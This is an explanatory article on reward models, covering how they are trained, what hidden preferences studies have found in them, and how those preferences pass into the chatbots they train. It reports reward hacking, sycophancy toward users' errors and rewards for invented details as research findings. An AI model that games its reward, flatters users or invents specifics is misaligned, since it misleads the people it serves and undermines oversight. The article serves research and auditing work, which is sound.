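# Inferring a hidden reward model's preferences from the outputs of the model it trained

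## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to reconstruct one from outside?

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers of chatbots use that number in training: answers with high scores become more likely, answers with low scores less so. The program gets its scoring from a large pile of human choices between answers, and nobody writes down everything those choices have in common. A liking for length or for bulleted lists can therefore sit in a reward model without its makers having decided on it. ("Liking" and "preference", used of a reward model, mean only that the number comes out higher.)

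Developers rarely publish their reward models. The public gets the finished chatbot, so an outsider has to infer the hidden scoring by sending it prompts and reading the answers. How much they can infer depends on how the scores shaped the chatbot during training.

### How developers train a chatbot

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, puts this stage at 30 trillion tokens and describes the result as a model with broad knowledge but no specification of how it should behave. The pretrained model already assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

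Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects example answers and trains the policy to imitate them. The training calculation doesn't include a reward, but a reward model can still influence the policy if it is used to choose the examples. To build chat examples for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA drew several candidate answers from another developer's model, GLM-5, and had a reward model select the best one. A policy trained on such examples may already reflect that reward model's preferences before anyone trains it against a reward.

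The reward model needs training of its own. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the developer fits a model to those choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a study from OpenAI, speak of millions of such judgments. The fitting needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out in their study of reward-model biases. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

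$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

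The formula also shows how a reward model can learn a preference that nobody wrote down. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a data collection behind many leading open reward models. Where only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If list formatting were the only feature a reward model could use, it would fit those choices best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. In real data, lists correlate with other qualities, such as completeness, and training divides the credit among them in a way nobody chose.

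Now the policy trains against the scores. It writes answers to a stock of prompts (16 to each, in the reinforcement-learning stage that NVIDIA describes), each answer receives a score, and an update to the weights makes the better-scoring answers more probable. Pushed far enough, this produces reward hacking: the policy raises its score through features that do not make the answers better. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting from the reference model, which is the policy as it stood just before training against the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the standard objective, which in this notation reads

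$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model. The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over those same answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The strength β scales this penalty. An answer that has become four times as probable is penalized by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points, at β = 0.1, and by 1.39 points at β = 1. A bonus of 0.64 points for lists can therefore outweigh the penalty for a large shift toward lists at β = 0.1, but only for a much smaller shift at β = 1, so the same reward model can leave a strong habit in one policy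 and a faint one in another. Because the penalty ties how far an answer's probability moves to how well it scored, one can, under some assumptions, work backwards from the changed probabilities to an implicit reward.

### What "the reward model" means in 2026

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a single reward model to human comparisons and trains a policy against it. By 2026, "the reward model" usually refers to a mixture of scorers.

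Some scorers are plain programs. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that judges whether a coding agent's work passes its tests. Its developers train it with the penalised objective above, using the SFT model as the reference, but the reward is a two-line rule that gives +1 if the verdict matches the test results and −1 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, calls such rewards verifiable and recommends them wherever the task permits, partly because a developer who knows the rule can reason about what it pushes the model toward. Open-ended helpfulness usually can't be scored by a rule like this.

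For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model acting as judge assesses an answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one number. The written criteria reveal only some of the preferences being rewarded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it, which is different from meeting the goal behind the rubric. For example, a judge that passes vague answers too easily adds a preference for vagueness that isn't in the rubric.

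Recent lab documents show how developers combine these methods. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports SFT, then simultaneous training on verifiable rewards in many environments, then RLHF with a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its evaluation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide lists verifiable rewards, RLHF and distillation from a panel of specialised teacher models. During distillation, the student writes answers and the teachers supply the training signal. NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers, each through its own pipeline. Microsoft's model learned from task feedback, human preferences and safety signals. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a reward that treats both unsafe compliance and needless refusal as defects, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026)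 also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that the documentation is often partial.

The mixture changes what an outsider is trying to reconstruct. The policy responds to the combined score, so a preference model with a strong bias towards long answers and a separate length penalty could cancel out and leave no visible habit. A student model can also pick up a habit from a teacher trained on a reward that was never applied to the student directly. When a pipeline has several rounds of training, the reference model is ambiguous too, because each round has its own starting point.

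### Four claims an auditor might make

"Reconstructing the reward model" can mean anything from noticing a verbal tic to writing a working copy of the scorer. This range includes four separate claims, ordered here by how much an outsider would have to establish. A case from OpenAI helps make each one concrete.

A habit claim, the weakest kind, is a claim that the policy does something more often than some baseline. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users noticed the growing habit in a later model, GPT-5.4. Anyone with enough answers from the old and new models could have measured the increase by counting the words, and the measurement would have been valid whatever the cause.

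A reward claim is the stronger claim that some reward signal favoured the habit. Outsiders could have come close to establishing this, because the goblin mentions clustered in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. However, the instructions behind that personality asked for playful language, so the clustering alone could not separate their effect from that of a reward. OpenAI settled the matter with evidence that only the developer had. Its researchers took answers written during training and compared the scores of those containing the creature words with the scores of answers to the same task that lacked them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

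That comparison doesn't show how much a goblin raised the score, because the 76.2% is only the share of datasets in which the score went up. A strength claim would give the size of the increase relative to the effects of other habits. It might say that a creature metaphor raised the score half as much as a numbered list, or that a confident tone raised it more than a small factual error lowered it. Such comparisons matter for safety because when good qualities conflict, their relative weights determine which one training favours. When Sodhi and colleagues translated one of OpenAI's reward models into a written rubric, the rubric ranked concrete, usable output above accuracy, and the researchers warned that training on such a signal could quietly amplify hallucinations. A simple list of what the reward model favours would have included both qualities without showing that ranking.

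The strongest claim is full reconstruction, which means finding a function that returns the same score as the developer's reward for any prompt and answer. Even then, the scores can't be fully determined from choices or outputs, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the policy that training aims for. Full reconstruction is hard even with direct access to the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues could query their reward models freely, and they used reinforcement learning to search for the rubric that best reproduced the models' choices. For one of the two groups of raters they studied, a judge using the resulting rubrics was about 76% accurate on pairs held back from the search, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network could copy the scores more closely than a rubric, but the result suggests how much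 of a reward model a readable description may miss.

Researchers who work from outputs often deliberately choose a more modest goal than recovering the developer's reward model. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards can lead to the same policy, and they seek only a reward that faithfully explains the change from the reference model to the trained one. Such a reward can support a habit claim and lend weight to a reward claim, but calling it the developer's reward model would require further argument.

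The four claims are in the order that someone starting from outputs would work through them, but not every reward preference shows up as a habit of the policy. A reward model may favour a behaviour that the reference model almost never produced. Training then had nothing to reinforce, so the policy never learned the behaviour and its outputs don't reveal the preference.

### What an auditor may be able to see

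How far up this order an auditor can get depends on access, which comes in roughly five levels:

- Text only: the auditor sends prompts and reads answers, the most restricted form of black-box access.
- Token probabilities: the auditor also sees how probable the policy made each token.
- The reference model: the auditor can also put the same prompts to the policy as it stood before training against the reward.
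- Reward-model queries: the auditor can submit a prompt with an answer and get back the score.
- Weights and training data: the auditor holds the models' internal parameters, together with the examples, comparisons and prompts that shaped them.

In practice, these levels of access are not always added in order. The method of Beigi and colleagues requires text from both the trained policy and the reference model, but no reward scores or training logs. NVIDIA has published the finished Nemotron 3 Ultra, its pretrained base model, a collection of post-training data and the generative reward model used for its RLHF, so anyone can query the reward model directly. The base model can't replace the reference model, because SFT takes place between the two and itself changes the policy's behavior. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot typically have only the first level of access.

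## What hidden preferences have been found by inspecting reward models directly?

An auditor who has only a chatbot's answers can best learn what to look for from research in which people scored answers directly with a reward model. The AI company Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, among others, have released reward models that anyone can query, and OpenAI has studied several of its own.

Length was among the first hidden preferences to attract attention, and by 2023 researchers had linked RLHF to needlessly long answers. Flattery was another early finding. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above plain truthful answers 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the flattering answers above helpful, truthful ones 45% of the time.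 Later studies have tried to identify which feature of an answer changes the score.

### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers tend to be more complete than short ones, so a reward model that scores them higher may be rewarding completeness rather than length. To test for the effect of length itself, an experimenter needs pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, only in length. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to create such counterfactual pairs.

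A single rewrite can't isolate the effect of one feature, because a language model that lengthens an answer also swaps words and smooths sentences, and the reward model may respond to those changes too. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Since both contain the rewriter's incidental changes, the effects of those changes should roughly cancel.

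They did this with 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's framing) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so they still penalised jargon, but far less than people did. They chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and their choices conflicted with human judgement in more than 50% of those comparisons. The reward models chose the list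 version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases.

Sycophancy is unusual because the reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did, but largely on different pairs. People picked the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each picked it half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on 50%. Comparing only the overall rates would miss this disagreement.

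The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. The reward models seem to have amplified these imbalances. On the controlled pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices across the five features, and −0.12 with people's choices.

To test the link, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further on them. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. A few hundred to a thousand examples were enough to shift a preference, so it is plausible that modest accidents in the original data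 created some of these preferences.

### Which biases persist in current reward models

Those four reward models were trained on older data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They added an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, for contrast.

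Fein and colleagues measured length bias on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model did so 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, which is no better than guessing, and 83.7% when it was verbose. All four newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose. The Allen Institute's model dropped from 81.2% to 56.2%, and the others dropped by between 7.5 and 14 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that was curated to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected.

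An auditor therefore can't assume even the direction of a length preference. The direction depends on the reward model's generation and probably also on the kind of question, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for longer responses on open-ended questions.

Reward models still favour overconfident answers. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers and changed nothing else. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A reward model should at least prefer a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged one, but on the mathematics questions the benchmark leader did so in only 0.7% of cases.

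To measure agreement with users, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right without help, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This is a stricter test than comparing flattering and neutral prose, because the model's earlier scores show that it could tell the right answer from the wrong one.

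Two of the biases were new to the literature. One is an order bias, in which a reward model's accuracy changes with the correct option's position in a list. When the options appeared in running text, the accuracy of the benchmark's top-ranked model on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but on another set of questions it did not differ.

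The other new bias is a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable the model made a given answer, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other models. A high value means that the answer reads more like that model's writing than like the other models'. They then correlated these values with the reward scores of 4,800 answers. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with individual language models, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how it ranked answers. Such a preference might push a policy towards sounding like Qwen, for example, in many small ways that would be hard to express as a rule about lists or tone.

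The researchers also tried to remove the biases by changing the reward models' internal activity. They averaged a model's activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as a direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. The penalty for hedging nearly vanished, and the length and position biases shrank in most of the models that had them. They found no clean fix for the bias toward agreeing with users, because every correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback. In these reward models, that bias seems to depend on some of the same internal activity as something useful.

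### Searching for biases that nobody had listed

All of these experiments began with a list of suspected preferences. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that doesn't need one. A language model reads a batch of answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the reward model scores the results. The search keeps features that the reward model favors and that a separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors. It then generates variations on those features and repeats the process.

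The measure of a bias here is the average difference in score between versions with and without feature $A$:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big]$$

Wang and colleagues ran the search on the Skywork model that led the benchmark. On questions about political opinions, the model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. It also favoured answers that claimed to "continuously learn" from conversations. When users asked for help with common unethical behaviour, it favoured answers describing the oversights that get people caught. On questions about made-up events, it favoured answers that quoted a named official without giving a source. The researchers followed up this last result with a broader test, in which invented details raised scores by 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to choosing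 the invented version about 93% of the time.

Some preferences exist only for certain prompts. Adding a list changed the Skywork model's score by only 0.02 points on a broad mixture of questions, but raised it by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. An auditor who sampled only general conversation would miss this preference.

Tests for length, tone and flattery would have missed both the triple spaces and the goblin metaphors that OpenAI traced to its Nerdy reward.

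### Translating a whole reward model into a rubric

Tests of single features don't show how a reward model trades one quality against another. ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), the method with which Sodhi and colleagues produced their rubrics, can bring out such trade-offs. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme. This model is the policy of the training run, though it writes rubrics and not chat answers.
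2. A second language model, which stays fixed, acts as judge. It applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement-learning update makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the policy's prompt to reflect what worked.

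The matching uses probabilities. If $p_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's, ARGO seeks

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{RM}} \,\|\, p_{\text{judge}})\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being better. A judge that also gives it 90% has no loss. One that gives it 60% picks the same winner but has a loss of 0.23, and one that gives it 30% has a loss of 0.79. A rubric therefore reduces the loss more if it captures how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

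Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models fitted to two groups of raters. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A favours answers that accept the user's premise and confidently affirm the user's view, and it marks down caution or a refusal to guess. It also ranks usable output above accuracy, valuing code, names and plans "even if minor inaccuracies" come with them. The rubric for B is nearly the opposite. It penalises menus of options, invented specifics and claims to have done things the model can't do, such as sending an email, and it prefers refusals of under 60 words without much apology. Oddly, it may also pass an answer in the wrong language if the answer reads fluently.

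These differences don't come purely from the raters' tastes, because the two groups saw different prompts and answers. A third reward model, for web pages, is a simpler example. Its raters compared pages on their looks, and the rubric put layout and typography above whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

Rubrics fitted to Population A's reward model reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human choices, which gives the rubric search a cleaner target. The same gap would appear if the reward model relied on a few surface features more consistently than people do, which would fit the correlations that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The experiment can't distinguish between these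 explanations, but under either one, a reward model appears to be easier to describe than the people whose choices it was trained on. That is mildly encouraging for attempts to reconstruct one.

Early rubrics for Population B contained explicit caps and overrides, and somewhat later ones gave percentages, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The rubrics that best predicted the reward model came from the end of training. They dropped most of these details and left the judge to balance the criteria, which makes them less useful to an auditor who wants to know the relative weights. A rubric may also omit a preference that the judge already shares with the reward model, since stating it would not improve the predictions.

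### Which preferences come from the raters?

If a reward model gives higher scores to lists because people prefer them, the developer may consider it to be working properly, whereas giving higher scores to triple spaces is plainly a fault. To tell such cases apart, researchers need to examine the human choices themselves.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven collections of comparisons between pairs of answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. An SAE is a network that breaks such data into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each collection had 32 features, with about four active in any pair. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much the feature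 changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, though many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured therefore comes at least partly from human choices.

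A reward model can fully adopt such a preference. One that Movva and colleagues trained on the LMArena votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. After they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

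The table sets the main findings beside what is known of human raters.

| Preference | In reward models | In human raters |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | Wins 89.5% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Shared, at about the same rate |
| Extra length | Wins 60.1% of pairs in older models; several newer ones penalise it (Fein and colleagues) | Wins 33.7% |
| Jargon | Wins 47.5% | Wins 20.9% |
| Vagueness | Wins about 61% | Wins much less often |
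| Confidence over hedging | A hedge costs a correct answer 22.6 points of accuracy | Partly shared: uncertainty costs 14 points in one collection |
| Agreement with a user's error | 24–63% of cases | Mixed evidence |
| Compliance over refusal | Strong in a model trained on LMArena votes | Shared by LMArena voters; reversed for unethical requests in HH-RLHF |
| Invented details | Bonus of 2.52 points (Wang and colleagues) | No direct comparison |
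| A particular model's style | Correlations of up to about 0.4, positive or negative | No direct comparison |
| Triple spaces, creature words | Found in one reward model each | No direct comparison |

Recent evidence gives less support to the early account of sycophancy, in which reward models learn it from raters who like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data could learn to agree with the user from cases where agreement was right, then apply this where it is wrong. That would fit the results of Fein and colleagues, though neither study tested it.

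AI judges favor flattery more than conventional reward models do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their sycophancy pairs to three commercial language models, the models chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers increasingly use such judges to train models.

Human raters also differ from one another. Jokes make raters more likely to prefer an answer in the Reddit data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, a collection built around differences in values, raters strongly favoured bullet points overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. The human figures for length and jargon came from paid workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, not from the people whose choices had trained the reward models. Some preferences that seem to originate in the reward model may therefore come from the original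 raters.

A reward model can also learn a preference that its annotators don't hold. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left. The annotators probably marked these answers down because sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when it is relevant.

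### How much do these methods miss?

Researchers can score every possible answer to a prompt only if the answers are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt designed to draw a brief reply. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 one-token answers but 10 billion two-token answers, and a normal chatbot reply is hundreds of tokens long.

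For ordinary answers, researchers have to sample, so what they find depends on what the sample contains. Wang and colleagues found candidate biases in only 7 of 20 topics. In a separate test with planted biases, their search worked best when some sampled answers had the relevant feature and others lacked it. The search found the triple spaces because one sampled answer contained a typing error, which led it from spelling mistakes to repeated words and then to extra spacing. Spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the score.

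Even a plausible explanation of a particular score often fails when tested. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. It then tested whether adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score, and whether removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. Even after training on feedback from the reward models themselves, only 38–48% of the explanations passed both tests, up from 25–40% before. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting of the answers. ARGO's rubrics have not had to pass such tests. They only need to predict choices, which a criterion can do if it is correlated with the real cause.

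Movva and colleagues' readable features captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing when predicting human choices. The remaining third may include subtle qualities that matter, unnamed biases, or both. Some preferences may not come from the comparisons used to train the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on.

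An auditor who works from outputs can use the catalogue as a list of hypotheses, but the list is open-ended, and reward models differ in whether they reward or penalize a given feature and how strongly. Some entries, perhaps including triple spaces, may never appear in the trained model's outputs.

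## Do a reward model's biases show up in the model it trains?

Many of a reward model's biases show up in the model it trains, but they can be much stronger or weaker there. The trained model learns from its own answers, so a bias's effect depends on how often those answers contain the favoured feature as well as on how much the feature raises the reward. If the reward model slightly favours lists, the trained model can end up writing them almost everywhere. Even a strong bias towards triple spaces may have no effect if the trained model almost never writes them.

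### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Under the usual training objective with a KL penalty, the ideal policy's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). If a feature adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the score and is unrelated to everything else the reward model scores, the ideal policy's odds of producing that feature are $e^{b/\beta}$ times the reference model's.

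The data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined implied a bonus of up to 0.64 points for lists. Suppose the reference model writes a list in 20% of its answers, and the policy is then fully optimised for a reward with this bonus. At β = 1, the odds of a list grow by a factor of 1.9, and the share of answers with lists rises to about 32%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 600 and the share rises to 99%, even though annotators chose the list answer about two times in three.

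Real training approaches this solution in small steps and may stop well short of it. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

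Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can magnify trivial preferences. If a reward model scores eight equally good answers, four with a list and four without, and adds 0.02 points for a list, the advantages are +1 for the answers with a list and −1 for the others, the same as if the bonus were 2 points. Usually the answers also differ in quality, and those differences outweigh a bonus of 0.02. But the closer the answers are in quality, the more a trivial preference determines which ones training reinforces.

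Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast these changes. Reflection, an AI company, was preparing its first open-weight model and wanted to know which behaviours reinforcement learning would make more common. It adapted an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the policy's answers, its log-odds are $L = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and they change during training at the rate

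$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here $k$ is a constant set by the training recipe. The selective advantage $g$ is the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus that of answers without it, measured in within-group standard deviations. A behaviour becomes more common if $g$ is positive, becomes less common if $g$ is negative, and stays about as common as it was after SFT if $g$ is near zero.

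The factor $p(1-p)$ favours behaviours that are already common. Suppose a reward model has a weak preference ($g$ = 0.2) for something in half of all answers and a preference ten times as strong ($g$ = 2) for something in 1% of them. The product $g\,p(1-p)$ is 0.05 for the common behaviour and about 0.02 for the rare one, so the weak preference initially shifts the log-odds two and a half times as fast. The rare behaviour speeds up as it spreads and may overtake the common one with enough training, so which habits look strongest depends partly on when training ends.

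Reflection fitted $k$ on one completed run, then used it with measurements from the start of training to forecast how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the best scores the starting policy could reach in repeated attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection reports a coarser result, that the equation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against template-like answers and needless formatting.

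A developer can measure $g$ at the start from a few dozen groups of scored answers. An outsider has no scores and sees only the combined effect of $g$, the starting share and the amount of training.

### Why some strong preferences leave no trace

Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the sampled answers, because $p$ is then zero and so is the rate of change, whatever the bonus. Actual training departs furthest from the ideal solution in such cases. Suppose the reference model would produce a behaviour once in a billion answers and the reward model gives it a bonus of 2 points. At β = 0.1 the formula multiplies its odds by about 485 million, so the ideal policy would show the behaviour in roughly a third of its answers. Reflection's main reinforcement-learning campaign, which it believes to be among the largest by any open lab, generated a little over 100 million answers.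 The behaviour would probably not occur even once in a sample of that size.

Developers meet the same limit when they want a behaviour that the policy lacks. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions that it couldn't answer, so it designed a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. But the starting policy rarely declined, so Reflection first had to teach the behaviour through SFT, using examples of which about two thirds were refusals to guess and one third were correct answers. Reinforcement learning then reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable. Without the SFT step, Beam might have kept guessing under a reward that favoured declining, and an outsider could easily have inferred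 that the reward favoured guessing.

Some biases don't reach the trained model because they affect every answer to a prompt equally. Reflection's conversational reward came from a language model that compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model. Such judges often favour the answer that comes first. Reflection kept the order the same for all answers to a given prompt, so any benefit from coming first applied to the whole group. GRPO removed that benefit by subtracting the group's average, so even a severe position bias could have had no effect on what the policy learned.

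Reflection also found that its reward model favoured longer answers, and subtracted a penalty that grew with length. An auditor who saw only Beam's outputs might conclude that the reward model had no length bias.

### Habits that the reward never scored

A second difficulty for the auditor is that a policy can acquire a habit that no reward favoured, if answers with that habit tend to score well for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average value changes between generations.

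Let $s(x, y)$ measure how much of a trait an answer shows, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega(x, y)$ be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be read off the text, the change in its average level $T$ is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive when the update makes answers with the trait more probable on average. If 10% of answers have the trait and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2, the share rises to 12% and the covariance is 0.02. The reward doesn't appear in the equation at all. It matters only through its effect on which answers become more probable, and the trait is carried along with them. If no answer has the trait, the covariance is zero, which is the sampling limit again. (The full equation has a second term for traits measured inside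 the model, where training can change the measurement itself.)

In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave a simple policy 512 prompts with 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended on a hidden quality of the answers, not on a separate trait they could have. This trait was either more common among good answers, less common among them, or unrelated to quality. It still spread when it was associated with high quality and declined when it was associated with low quality.

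They then tried this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right. To measure sycophancy, they gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

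Models trained on hints that were right at least 50% of the time learned to follow almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, hardly followed wrong hints. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random choice. The reward was perfectly accurate, and the models learned to agree with hints when doing so helped them earn it.

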